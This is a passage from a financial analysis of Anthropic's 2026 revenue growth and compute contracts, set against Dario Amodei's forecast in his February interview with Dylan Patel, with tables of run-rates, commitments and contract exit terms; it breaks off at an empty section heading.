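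Dylan Patel's estimates start from a much higher figure for 2026 and grow far more slowly, by about two-thirds in 2027 and 40% in 2028. By 2029 the industry adds only a third of what Amodei guessed. But using everything built since the start of 2026 would still cost at least $2.4 trillion a year, so Amodei's conclusion holds even without threefold growth. The price of compute could also rise. Patel thought OpenAI and Anthropic would have to pay $25 billion to $50 billion per gigawatt to get 70% of the world's compute in 2028, which would increase their spending much more than their computing power.

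Patel had asked why Anthropic's compute purchases didn't match Amodei's beliefs about how soon powerful AI would arrive. He objected that the total Amodei gave in reply was "for the industry," and Amodei agreed. A total for all companies doesn't explain how much one company buys. Much of the spending comes from Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, whose combined investment plans for 2026 came to about $600 billion. Unlike Anthropic, they have other profitable businesses to pay for a bad year in AI.

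Anthropic also can't simply wait for the industry to build capacity and then rent it. Dylan Patel explained that most data center developers need a customer to sign a contract before they can borrow the money to build. SpaceX and Meta can afford to build first and find customers later, but SpaceX has charged Anthropic far more than the usual price. The industry's trillions in spending therefore consist partly of promises by companies like Anthropic, and the total will be smaller if those companies hold back.

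Amodei had called Patel's guess for Anthropic alone, 10 gigawatts at about $100 billion a year, too small. The August estimates support him, with Anthropic growing from under 2 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to more than 5 at the end. Another tripling, which Patel rounded to 18 gigawatts, would cost $180 billion to $270 billion a year by the end of 2027. That is roughly what a company would need to support revenue in the hundreds of billions, as Amodei said he intended.

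The contracts in Anthropic's prospectus are on a similar scale. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) counted about $45.8 billion of longer-term compute spending expected in the year to September 2027. Capacity from SpaceX would add about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, bringing the year's total to around $83 billion. At Amodei's prices, all the world's AI compute in mid-2027 would cost at least $1 trillion a year. Anthropic's spending is therefore enormous for a company of its age, but less than a tenth of the worldwide total he cited when asked about Anthropic.

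### What the purchases reveal about Amodei's forecast

Patel said that Amodei's worldview seemed compatible with trillions of dollars of value being ten years away. "That's just not my view," Amodei replied, adding that he found it hard to see how AI revenue could fail to reach the trillions before 2030. In the slowest case he considered plausible, the geniuses arrive in 2028, when revenue is in the low hundreds of billions, and revenue reaches the trillions two years later.

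That slow case closely resembles the future Anthropic is buying for. Amodei seems to tell interviewers what he thinks is most likely, and to sign contracts the company could survive if things went slowly. This isn't dishonest or even unusual, since a homeowner can think a fire very unlikely and still insure the house. So Patel can't infer from Anthropic's cautious purchases that Amodei privately expects powerful AI to take a long time, because someone who expected it soon but strongly feared bankruptcy would buy the same amount.

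Amodei was less consistent about how long the revenue could lag behind the technology. Early in the discussion he allowed for a gap of up to five years, but later he called three years the longest plausible gap. If five years is possible and the technology arrives in 2028, the trillions in revenue might not come until 2033, and he was too confident that they would come by 2030. If 2030 is the latest date, Anthropic could order much more compute for that year with little risk that the revenue would come late. It would still have to worry about its own share, since the trillions he predicted were for AI in general and customers might prefer a rival's models. Neither man discussed that risk when they argued about the compute order, although it gives even someone fully confident in AI a reason to buy less.

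Mowshowitz accepted that a company growing tenfold a year has to be somewhat conservative unless it is prepared to gamble everything, but he still thought Amodei's predictions about the impact of AI "do not square" with his predictions about its abilities. He wrote that Amodei was "not burning enough boats" if he was as confident as he sounded. Some investors had a different worry. MBI Deep Dives' *Lipstick on Frontier AI "Pigs"* reported that many people found the interview reassuring for AI stocks, but expressed "consternation" about both Anthropic and any supplier whose earnings depend on Anthropic increasing its compute spending.

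### Patel's change of mind

In February, Patel was arguing from Amodei's forecast, which he didn't share. He would then have put superintelligence at least the better part of a decade away. On 13 November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) wrote that he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. This is close to the view he had accused Amodei of not acting on.

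This doesn't affect whether Amodei's February statements were consistent. Patel's reasons for changing his mind are more relevant, because they concern the one use of compute that doesn't require customers. He cited METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. After spending three months inside Anthropic, METR concluded that the company was progressing on well-defined tasks twice as fast as a year earlier, and that its use of AI had probably caused most of the acceleration. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

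If AI can do this much research, spare compute is worth more to Anthropic than Amodei's remarks about diminishing returns imply. But research brings in money only after it has produced a better model and customers have bought it, and Anthropic has to pay the data center's owner in the meantime. A company could run out of cash in twelve months even if it were sure that its surplus compute would produce a breakthrough in eighteen.

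Patel's newer views also give Amodei some support. On 24 November, Patel (2026) said in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that current models remain worse than humans at almost everything. GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous in mathematics, but it can't do his video editor's job. Patel attributes this to missing abilities rather than to customers being slow to adopt the models, so it isn't evidence of diffusion in Amodei's sense. But a company that had ordered compute expecting such mathematical feats to bring in trillions in revenue right away would have ordered too early.

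Forecasts have generally shortened since then. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, described many people reconsidering their timelines after METR's report. But forecasters still disagree widely. In a conversation published by Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo put it above 50% and expected superintelligence in 2027. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040, so if he is right, compute bought to match Kokotajlo's forecast could arrive more than a decade early. Amodei has to sign contracts without knowing who is right. On 19 November he told CNBC that Anthropic's compute needs were difficult to predict, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says predicting compute demand is difficult* (2026).

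## How Anthropic's revenue grew against the forecast

By the end of October 2026, Anthropic's revenue was ahead of the tenfold growth that Amodei had declined to bet on in February, but it was growing far more slowly than in the spring. The slowdown matters because the trillion-dollar order in his example depended on two years of tenfold growth, and 2026 was only the first.

### The record before 2026

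Amodei told Patel that revenue went from zero to $100 million in 2023, to $1 billion in 2024 and to $9 billion or $10 billion in 2025. These figures are run-rates at the end of each year. The prospectus reports recognized revenue, which was much lower in the same years, at $41 million, $386 million and $4.6 billion (Parekh 2026, in *AI*).

The lists agree well after accounting for that difference. The table shows booked revenue estimated from Amodei's run-rates, using the same smooth-growth calculation as before.

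| Year | Run-rate by Amodei's account | Revenue if growth was smooth | Revenue booked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | zero to $100 million | no estimate from a zero start | $41 million |
| 2024 | $100 million to $1 billion | $391 million | $386 million |
| 2025 | $1 billion to $9–10 billion | $3.6–3.9 billion | $4.6 billion |

Anthropic's booked revenue almost exactly matched the estimate for 2024. It exceeded the estimate for 2025 because much of that year's growth came early. In the middle of 2025, according to The Singju Post, Amodei said revenue was "well above 4" billion dollars, when smooth tenfold growth would have brought it to about $3.2 billion. Booked revenue grew 9.4-fold in 2024 and 11.9-fold in 2025, so growth was roughly tenfold a year by booked revenue as well as by run-rate.

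In the same remarks, Amodei said the company was being conservative and assuming that revenue "can't grow 10x this time". Revenue then grew 10x, or very close to it. In February 2026, he again guessed that growth would slow during the year.

### 2026 against both paths

The table shows Anthropic's revenue in each quarter beside what a company on the tenfold or fivefold path would have booked. Both paths start from a run-rate of $10 billion at the beginning of January 2026. The first-quarter revenue comes from Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026) and the later quarters from Rijo. The first-quarter growth rate is approximate because it depends on revenue for the fourth quarter of 2025, which is a rounded total for the year minus the earlier quarters.

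| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue booked | Tenfold path | Fivefold path | Growth on previous quarter | The same growth kept up for a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | $3.1 billion | about 130% | about 28-fold |
| Second | $11.6 billion | $6.0 billion | $4.6 billion | 144% | 36-fold |
| Third | $17.0 billion | $10.7 billion | $6.9 billion | 46.7% | 4.6-fold |

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue annualizes to about $68 billion. Tenfold growth would have put the annualized figure at about $42 billion in mid-August, the middle of that quarter, and fivefold growth would have put it at about $27 billion. Anthropic was about 60% ahead of the tenfold forecast, which Amodei had thought too risky to buy compute for. It booked $33.2 billion over the first nine months of 2026, compared with $20.1 billion under tenfold growth. Fivefold growth would have brought in only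 about $25 billion in the whole year.

The starting point makes little difference. The Cyprus Mail (2026) reported a run-rate of about $9 billion at the end of 2025, rather than $10 billion. Using that figure would lower both paths by a tenth and increase Anthropic's lead.

Most of the lead over the forecast came in the first half of the year. At a developer conference in May, Amodei said that revenue and usage had grown 80-fold in the first quarter "if you were to annualize it", according to CEOInterviews' *Dario Amodei on company growth*. Anthropic had planned for anything from a little growth to tenfold. The 80-fold figure assumes that the first quarter's rate of growth continues for a full year. Fortune (2026) reported that the run-rate had reached $30 billion, three times its level at the start of the year. Tripling every quarter would multiply revenue by 3⁴, or 81, in a year.

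### The latest run-rate

Anthropic's run-rate revenue as of 31 October was about $81 billion. The company left the figure blank when it first amended its prospectus and added it on 10 November. It calculates the run-rate by multiplying usage fees from the last 28 days by 13, then adding 12 times one month's subscription fees (Ehsan, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*, 2026). Anthropic relies on its own data and cautions that the result is neither a forecast nor a substitute for recognized revenue (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026).

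The next table compares the run-rates from May onward with the two paths. The Cyprus Mail attributed the July figure to a person familiar with the matter, and Ehsan calculated the September figure. The May run-rate is assumed to be from the end of the month.

| Date in 2026 | Run-rate | Tenfold path | Fivefold path | Lead over the tenfold path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of May | $47 billion | $26 billion | $19 billion | 13 weeks |
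| End of July | over $65 billion | $38 billion | $25 billion | 12 weeks |
| End of September | $71 billion | $56 billion | $33 billion | 5 weeks |
| End of October | $81 billion | $68 billion | $38 billion | 4 weeks |

The last column shows how long the tenfold path would take to reach Anthropic's revenue on each date. Between the end of July and the end of October, Anthropic's lead shrank from about three months to one because its revenue, though still growing, grew more slowly than the path.

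The tenfold path reaches $100 billion at the end of December. If Anthropic kept growing at October's rate of 14% a month, it would finish the year at about $105 billion, or about $94 billion at its average rate since July. In August, investors expected $100 billion to $120 billion for 2026, according to the Financial Times as cited by The Free Press Journal. The Free Press Journal article describes this range as 2026 revenue, but it makes sense only as a year-end run-rate, because Anthropic would otherwise have to book at least $67 billion in the fourth quarter to reach it.

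### How much growth has slowed

Revenue that grows fivefold in a year grows about 49.5% a quarter. Anthropic's revenue grew 46.7% in the third quarter, slightly slower than the fivefold pace in Amodei's warning, but from a much higher base. His warning concerned a company growing fivefold from $10 billion, and by August Anthropic's revenue was nearly $70 billion.

Anthropic's revenue grew by $5.4 billion in the third quarter, after growing by $6.8 billion in the second. Cape Fear Advisors found that the third quarter was the first on record in which revenue grew by fewer dollars than in the quarter before. Under exponential growth, revenue rises by more dollars each quarter, even at a modest rate. To grow at a tenfold annual pace from its second-quarter revenue, Anthropic would have had to add about $9 billion in the third quarter.

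This is hard to see in comparisons with the previous year. Third-quarter revenue was 12.3 times what it had been a year earlier, but most of that increase had happened by June.

Lower prices explain a small part of the slowdown. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that price cuts and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Without those reductions, revenue would have grown 52%, which compounds to 5.3-fold a year. This calculation probably overstates the effect, since customers tend to use more when the price falls. Still, it shows that a small change in quarterly revenue can move annualized growth from below fivefold to above it.

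A shortage of compute may also have held growth back. Amodei said in May that the first-quarter surge had caused the company's "difficulties with compute", and a company can't earn revenue from requests it can't serve. If the shortage continued into the summer, third-quarter revenue is a weaker measure of demand than it seems. The price cuts are some evidence against this explanation, because a seller with no spare capacity has little reason to charge less. But newer models may cost less to run, and competition may have forced the cuts.

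The run-rates suggest a sharper slowdown than the quarterly accounts do. From the end of July to the end of October, the run-rate rose by about 25%, which compounds to only 2.4-fold a year. The quarterly growth rate is slower to show a slowdown because it compares average revenue over three months with the average over the previous three, and so still includes growth from May and June. In October alone the run-rate rose 14%, which compounds to 4.9-fold a year, but Ehsan notes that one strong month can push the figure up quickly.

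Cape Fear Advisors made two revenue projections for the four quarters after September. If revenue keeps growing at the third quarter's rate, Anthropic will book $193.6 billion over that year. If the growth rate instead keeps falling by about two-thirds each quarter, as it did between the second quarter and the third, the total will be $81.7 billion. The lower projection implies annualized revenue of about $78 billion in the fourth quarter. Anthropic had already passed that level by the end of October, so this projection now looks too pessimistic. The higher one looks too optimistic, because it would require an average annualized pace of almost $100 billion across the fourth quarter.

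### Revenue that may not recur

Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, came from customers that violated its usage policy. The run-rate can also include revenue from such customers, which the company presumably loses when it finds them and cuts them off.

This hardly changes the comparison with Amodei's paths. Even if all of the $2.3 billion came in the third quarter, annualized revenue from other customers would be about $59 billion, well above the $42 billion of the tenfold path. The growth rate depends more on the timing, and Cape Fear Advisors noted that Anthropic gives no split by quarter. Revenue from other customers grew by 27%, or 2.6-fold a year, if all of the $2.3 billion came in the third quarter, and by 84%, or more than elevenfold a year, if it all came in the second. Neither extreme is likely, but nobody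 outside the company can calculate the growth rate of its legitimate business precisely.

Existing customers will also find it hard to repeat their 2026 spending growth. Rijo reports that Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900% in September. Companies usually calculate this by comparing what a group of customers pays now with what it paid a year earlier, so Anthropic's older customers were spending about nine times as much. A firm that now pays $10 million a year would have to pay $90 million to repeat that increase. If existing customers don't increase their spending that much, Anthropic will need new customers on a scale it has not needed before.

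Anthropic warned investors about slower growth and, by Parekh's account, said the slowdown could be significant. Companies that sell shares have legal reasons to include such warnings, so the warning alone is weak evidence. Anthropic's projection of $190 billion to $200 billion in revenue for 2028, which Reuters reported and The Free Press Journal repeated in August, is more informative because it is specific. The projected revenue is about half of what the company in Amodei's example, whose growth comes a year late, would collect in 2028, and even that company couldn't pay for the compute it ordered. However, managers preparing a share sale have a motive to choose a target they expect to beat, and Anthropic has beaten cautious forecasts before.

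Investors noticed the slowdown even while revenue was ahead of the tenfold path. Weinberg, in *Anthropic’s Rapid But Slowing Growth Could Weigh on IPO Valuation*, reported that some potential investors expected Anthropic to restrain its valuation target after a private meeting with the company in October. This supports the idea that money becomes harder to raise when growth disappoints. But the effect was mild, as Anthropic later sold its shares at $83, above its announced range, according to Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share*.

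### Where the trillion-dollar order would stand now

If Anthropic had placed the order, it would owe $1 trillion a year from the end of 2027. It would have 14 months to grow from a run-rate of $81 billion at the end of October 2026 to $1 trillion. The table extends several growth rates to the end of 2027. The last column uses the earlier simple model, in which revenue keeps growing at the same rate until it covers the bill.

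| Growth per year from the end of October 2026 | Run-rate at end of 2027 | Money needed from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 8.6-fold, the rate required | $1,000 billion | none |
| 4.6-fold, as in the third quarter | $485 billion | $136 billion |
| 2.4-fold, as from July to October | $226 billion | $810 billion |
| 1.7-fold, roughly what the reported 2028 projection implies | $150 billion | about $2 trillion |

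At the third quarter's rate, Anthropic's head start from early 2026 would help a great deal. The company would need $136 billion, less than the $146.6 billion of cash, short-term investments and available credit that Nolan says it had at the end of September. It might well survive if it still had that money and could pay its other costs. At the July-to-October rate, its revenue would end 2027 slightly below the $250 billion of Amodei's fivefold case, and the order would probably ruin it, even though its revenue has been ahead of the tenfold path so far in 2026.

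### What one year of results can show

Amodei's caution looks worst if the same choice is moved back a year. At the beginning of 2025, Anthropic's run-rate was about $1 billion. A company that ordered compute for tenfold growth in each of the next two years would have needed a run-rate of about $100 billion by the end of 2026, and Anthropic is likely to finish close to that. The same bet at the beginning of 2024 would have required $10 billion by the end of 2025, and revenue reached $9 billion or $10 billion. Amodei wrongly expected growth to slow in 2025, while a forecast of continued tenfold growth would have been nearly right both times.

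These successes are evidence that the curve is more durable than a cautious person would assume, but weaker evidence than two independent trials would be, because both bets include the growth of 2025. They also involve much smaller sums. Growing from $1 billion to $100 billion meant winning a large share of spending on software and programming. To grow from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a year, Anthropic would have to add $900 billion in annual sales, and Amodei had good reason to doubt that customers could change their budgets that quickly.

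A good first year also changes the odds only modestly. Suppose that in February an optimist gave each further year of tenfold growth an 80% chance and a pessimist gave it 30%. If 2026 does end at $100 billion, the result favors the optimist by 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7 to one. But the compute order depended on tenfold growth in both years. If the two years are independent, even the optimist should have put the chance of that at 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. Accepting the other 36%, a ruinous shortfall, would have been reckless unless the company had some way to limit the damage, even if the first year went well.

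The results are a better test of smaller orders. Anthropic could have sold more in early 2026 if it had bought more compute for that year, so in hindsight it probably bought too little. The purchases may still have been reasonable given what Amodei knew when he made them. That depends on how likely the surge looked then, and he has not published the probabilities he used.

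## How firmly compute contracts bind the buyer

Amodei's argument assumes that an AI company has to commit to buying compute long before it knows its revenue, and has to keep paying if the revenue doesn't come. Both are true of most of the compute Anthropic has bought. But the company can exit some of its contracts, and it has started ordering buildings before chips so it doesn't have to decide everything at once.

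### How far ahead Anthropic orders

Anthropic signed its main contract with Microsoft in November 2025, and the term begins in November 2026, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain's Nscale* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay $45 billion over six years to rent computers at a West Virginia campus run by Nscale, a British company. That capacity should come online in late 2027, according to Vested Finance's *Anthropic is spending billions to make sure AI demand never runs out*. In both contracts, the wait between signing and the start of service fits Amodei's estimate of one to two years. Anthropic has also ordered capacity on TPUs, the AI chips Google designs, for delivery between 2028 and 2031.

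SpaceX delivered much faster, signing with Anthropic in May 2026 and beginning to supply capacity that month, because it already had machines running. So the lead time applies to capacity that someone still has to build. A company that runs short can rent existing machines almost at once, though at a much higher price. But nobody has $1 trillion a year of spare machines, so a buyer placing the order in Amodei's example would have to wait.

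Parekh puts Anthropic's compute at 1.4 gigawatts in 2025, 5 in 2026, 9.5 in 2027 and more than 15 in 2028. On those figures it roughly doubles in 2027, whereas Dylan Patel projected that it would more than triple.

### What Anthropic has signed

In the amended prospectus of 2 November, Anthropic put its commitments at about $895.4 billion. It expected to pay $69.8 billion of that in the twelve months after September 2026. About $213.8 billion was conditional or could be terminated. The amendment of 10 November raised the total to $900.9 billion and the twelve-month figure to $70.7 billion.

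About half of the newer total, an estimated $451.2 billion, is future payments on leases that Anthropic had signed but that hadn't started by 30 September, according to AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026). The next table shows a timetable calculated from the figures EconoTimes took from the 10 November amendment.

| Period | Payments expected | Average per year |
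|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $71 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | $117 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | $449.3 billion | $30 billion |

The heaviest payments therefore fall between late 2027 and 2030. Even then, they average less than an eighth of the $1 trillion yearly bill in Amodei's example.

Only part of the total has a year-by-year schedule. Cape Fear Advisors found $5.2 billion due in the last quarter of 2026, $29.2 billion in 2027 and $44.4 billion in 2028, excluding leases that haven't started and contracts signed after September. Anthropic puts its commitments for the coming twelve months at $69.8 billion. Adding a full year of SpaceX fees to its longer-term contracts would give $83 billion, so the company probably counts those fees only until the date it could leave the SpaceX contract.

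The largest contracts bind Anthropic to very different degrees.

| Supplier | Amount | Period | Ways out for Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, cloud services | at least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | only if Google commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it |
| Amazon | at least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | only if Amazon does the same |
| Microsoft | at least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to mid-2033 | the same, plus any block of capacity Microsoft hasn't delivered |
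| Broadcom, chip leases | $161.2 billion in the draft prospectus | five-year leases | only on default |
| SpaceX | up to $120.5 billion | into 2029 | 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Google and others, TPU capacity | $125–150 billion | delivery 2028 to 2031 | payments depend on delivery, price and other conditions |
| Nscale | up to $44.6 billion | six years | lapses if Nscale can't find financing |
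| Lambda | $34.9 billion of a larger contract | not stated | Anthropic may terminate, because Lambda missed a deadline |
| AMD | over $20 billion in the draft prospectus | not stated | depends on price, financing and capacity terms |

These rows don't add up to $895.4 billion because some are minimums and others are maximums, the total excludes the TPU order for 2028 to 2031, and the table omits most of the data center leases.

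### Why the published totals differ

Between September and November, journalists gave many different totals for Anthropic's commitments. The earliest came from a confidential draft prospectus that Reuters saw in September. Utah's KSL carried the Reuters report as *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*. When Anthropic published its filing on 26 October, Fortune ran two articles with different totals. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) covered the company's compute strategy, while Kahn compared its commitments with those of its customers.

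| Total | When | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $518 billion | 29 September | Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Broadcom, SpaceX's xAI and AMD, in the draft |
| $542–567 billion | 26 October | $417 billion of contracts starting in 2026 and 2027, plus the TPU order for 2028 to 2031 |
| $475 billion | 26 October | cloud purchases only, including Nscale and Lambda |
| up to $750 billion | 26 October | the same cloud purchases plus deals to lease chips |
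| $895.4 billion | 2 November | nearly all purchase commitments and leases, including leases not yet started |
| $900.9 billion | 10 November | the same, updated |

The $518 billion is the sum of the commitments Anthropic listed in the draft: $111.1 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon, $31.4 billion for Microsoft, $161.2 billion for the Broadcom leases, up to $84.5 billion for xAI and over $20 billion for AMD. KSL also reported that about 80% of the total was non-cancellable or had to be paid regardless of use. The Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Broadcom commitments together make up that share.

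The $475 billion total omits the chip leases, so it is smaller than the September figure even though Anthropic had signed more contracts since. Of that total, $389.9 billion is for Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX, and the rest is for Nscale and Lambda. Forlini also put the rent on a five-year lease at $125.2 billion. Adding that rent and the top estimate for the TPU order to the $475 billion gives $750 billion, which is probably how Kahn got the larger total.

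Two other totals that circulated, $637 billion and $800 billion, are harder to trace. The first may be the $475 billion plus the $161.2 billion of Broadcom leases, which comes to about $636 billion. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) counted $321.4 billion of leases that Anthropic had signed by 30 June but that hadn't begun. The second total may be the $475 billion plus these leases, which comes to about $796 billion. Both explanations are guesses from the arithmetic. The $530 billion total in Vaughan's *The Attractive Economics Behind Anthropic Data Center Sprint* covers only data center leasing deals.

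Forlini wrote that Anthropic signed the $417 billion of contracts on 31 December 2025. But Anthropic can't have committed to most of that money in 2025, because it signed with Google in March 2026, with Amazon in April and with SpaceX from May onward. Anyone using the December date would wrongly conclude that Amodei had already committed the company to $417 billion before he spoke to Patel in February.

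The $895.4 billion is the best single figure for what Anthropic has promised, but it overstates what the company would have to pay if it wanted to stop. About three-quarters of it, $681.6 billion, is unconditional and cannot be terminated. AIStockWire uses a narrower list that leaves out data center leases and counts some contracts at their maximum value. Of the $671.5 billion on that list, AIStockWire classifies $441.7 billion, about two-thirds, as non-cancelable.

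### Paying Google for unused capacity

Google's cloud contract is the clearest example of take-or-pay. Anthropic promised to spend at least $121.3 billion over a little more than seven years. "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference," the company wrote in the draft that Reuters saw. If Anthropic spent only $90 billion over the term, it would owe Google another $31.3 billion.

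Google's contract allows some adjustments and exceptions to this payment, according to Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, but it doesn't let Anthropic leave if demand falls. Amazon's contract has similar terms and ends three years later. Microsoft's is slightly looser, since Anthropic can drop capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver, but that doesn't help Anthropic if customer demand arrives late.

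Sean calculates that the three minimums come to about $34 billion a year if spread evenly over their terms. Anthropic would owe this even if it lost all its customers, so these contracts closely fit Amodei's description of the problem.

Anthropic is trying to get similar promises from its own customers by offering businesses lower prices if they sign non-cancelable, multi-year contracts with a minimum spend. By June 2026 customers had contracted for about $10.8 billion of services that Anthropic had yet to deliver, according to Kahn. That is just over 2% of the $475 billion of cloud purchases, so the customer contracts would have to be far larger to protect Anthropic from a bad forecast.

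### Leasing chips and borrowing the rent

Cloud companies own their machines and can use them for other customers if Anthropic leaves. A chip lease is harder to end because the chips' owner has usually borrowed money to buy them specifically for Anthropic. In the case Epoch AI studied, AI XPV Platform borrowed from investors, bought racks holding more than a gigawatt of Google's TPUs, and leased them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's rent pays the interest and repays the loans. If Anthropic could cancel when demand was weak, the lenders would be left with used chips that few people wanted. They would presumably charge much more for that risk or refuse to lend.

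Leasing also keeps Anthropic's own equipment purchases small. Global Data Center Hub noted that it spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026. That figure is a poor measure of the company's caution, because other companies buy most of the equipment, relying on Anthropic's promise to rent it.

Broadcom has agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion for rent on leased equipment, under an agreement effective from 31 March 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). When an Anthropic subsidiary owes Broadcom its quarterly rent, Anthropic can issue a note, which is a written promise to pay later, instead of sending cash. Anthropic can't draw the loan as cash or use it for anything else.

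The notes carry interest at 9% a year, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the contract calls a "Breach Period". Anthropic doesn't pay this interest in cash as it accrues. Every quarter the interest goes onto the amount owed and starts earning interest itself, so a debt of *D* dollars at 9% grows after *n* quarters to

*D* · (1 + 0.09/4)^*n*

A $1 billion rent payment would become a debt of $1.09 billion after one year and $1.56 billion after five if it stayed unpaid. At 13%, the five-year debt would be $1.90 billion. The ordinary rate is close to the 8.5% that lenders without Broadcom's guarantee charged for part of the AI XPV financing, so Broadcom isn't giving Anthropic much of a discount.

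Broadcom's notes would help if revenue came a year late, as in Amodei's example. Anthropic could postpone some of its rent and repay it, with about 9% added, once the revenue arrived. The notes would be much less useful if the revenue never came, because Anthropic would then owe the rent plus several years of interest. And $42 billion is small compared with the $609 billion gap in the trillion-dollar case.

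### Leaving SpaceX on 90 days' notice

Anthropic's contracts with SpaceX are very different. In the first version, from May 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but either side could leave with 90 days' notice, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). News reports used the three-year total of nearly $45 billion. But Cape Fear Advisors, in *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, calculated that Anthropic was firmly committed to at most about $3.8 billion, which is three months' fees and about a twelfth of that total.

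By October Anthropic had expanded the arrangement to as much as $120.5 billion. It expected full delivery in December 2026, when the fee would reach about $3.1 billion a month. Under the new terms, neither company can leave during an initial period, which ends in January 2027 for one agreement and in March for the other. After that, either can leave with 90 days' notice. Cape Fear Advisors calculated that Anthropic could leave one agreement by early April and the other by the end of May.

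Eight months at the full rate, from October 2026 to May 2027, would cost $24.8 billion. The minimum is lower, because SpaceX reaches full delivery only in December and one agreement can end sooner. Anthropic is therefore bound to pay at most about a fifth of the $120.5 billion from October onward. If it learned in early 2027 that revenue would be a year late, it could stop paying SpaceX before the summer. Amodei's bankruptcy scenario would be close to impossible if all compute came on these terms, because the buyer would never owe more than a few months of fees for compute it didn't need.

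SpaceX can leave too. It trains its own Grok models at the COLOSSUS II site, which also serves Anthropic, according to the SpaceX prospectus quoted by Willison (2026). It would have the most reason to take the machines back when compute was scarce and its own models needed them, which is probably also when Anthropic would need them most. PitchBook (2026) estimated that an emergency move to other suppliers would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion. That estimate dates from the second quarter, before the contracts grew, so the cost would presumably be higher now.

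The short notice therefore protects Anthropic well against buying too much compute, but increases its risk of having too little. SpaceX can reclaim its machines, but in exchange it gave up the certainty of three years of income from them. Most suppliers can't accept those terms, because they need a long contract to borrow against.

### Ordering the building before the chips

Anthropic also postpones part of the decision through a program it calls Anthropic Direct, under which it leases dedicated data centers and chips instead of buying computing from a cloud company. It secures data center capacity early but waits to order chips "until our specific compute needs are more certain," as Cape Fear Advisors quoted from the prospectus. Other companies find the land and power, then build and run the facilities.

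In August, for example, Anthropic announced a partnership with Macquarie Asset Management and GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund. They are setting up a company called Theseus Infrastructure to develop data centers and lease them to Anthropic long-term, according to Macquarie (2026). Funds managed by Macquarie will own the company with GIC, so Anthropic doesn't need to raise the money for the buildings itself.

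This matters because chips make up most of the cost. In the building program Epoch AI studied, chips accounted for about 70% of the debt. They also wear out or become obsolete sooner than buildings, so their share of the yearly cost is probably higher.

A rough calculation shows how much the delay could help. Take the trillion-dollar order again, and suppose that buildings and power make up 30% of the bill while chips make up 70%. Anthropic commits to all the buildings two years ahead but takes chips only as revenue appears. When revenue is *R* billion dollars a year, it pays $300 billion for the buildings and 0.7*R* for the chips it needs. Its yearly loss is

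300 + 0.7*R* − *R* = 0.3 · (1,000 − *R*)

If Anthropic had committed to everything at the start, the loss would be 1,000 − *R*. Waiting to order the chips reduces that loss by 70% at every level of revenue. The money needed after a one-year delay falls from $609 billion to about $183 billion, and the money needed on the fivefold path falls from $395 billion to about $119 billion.

Anthropic couldn't do quite this well in practice. It would have to order chips some months before using them, and if it waited for certainty, rivals might already have bought them, leaving it with powered buildings but no chips. According to Vested Finance, Google and Microsoft had both discussed taking the Nscale capacity that Anthropic eventually got.

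Power has to be committed to early, and its contracts also last longest. Some of Anthropic's power agreements run for 20 years, while its chip leases run for five. If demand proved permanently lower, Anthropic could stop ordering chips fairly soon but might be paying for electricity capacity into the 2040s. It could perhaps transfer a site with power to another company, which would probably be easier than finding someone to take five-year-old chips. Anthropic can also terminate some leases that haven't begun.

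Amodei's example assumes the whole order is a single decision made two years ahead. Anthropic Direct weakens that assumption considerably, but Anthropic hasn't used that method for everything it buys. The Broadcom leases already commit it to chips, and it ordered the TPUs for 2028 to 2031 two to five years before delivery.

Anthropic also spreads out its decisions by signing many contracts instead of one. Between the draft that Reuters saw and the November amendment, its minimum with Google rose from $111.1 billion to $121.3 billion, and its minimum with Microsoft from $31.4 billion to $44.9 billion. The ceiling with SpaceX rose from $84.5 billion to $120.5 billion. AIStockWire traced $245 billion of contracts that Anthropic signed or amended after June. A buyer that adds to its orders every few months can stop when revenue disappoints, and is then committed only to the orders it has already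 placed, not to everything in its most optimistic forecast. But with a lead time of one to two years, a fast-growing company's outstanding orders can be several times its current size.

### When the supplier can't deliver

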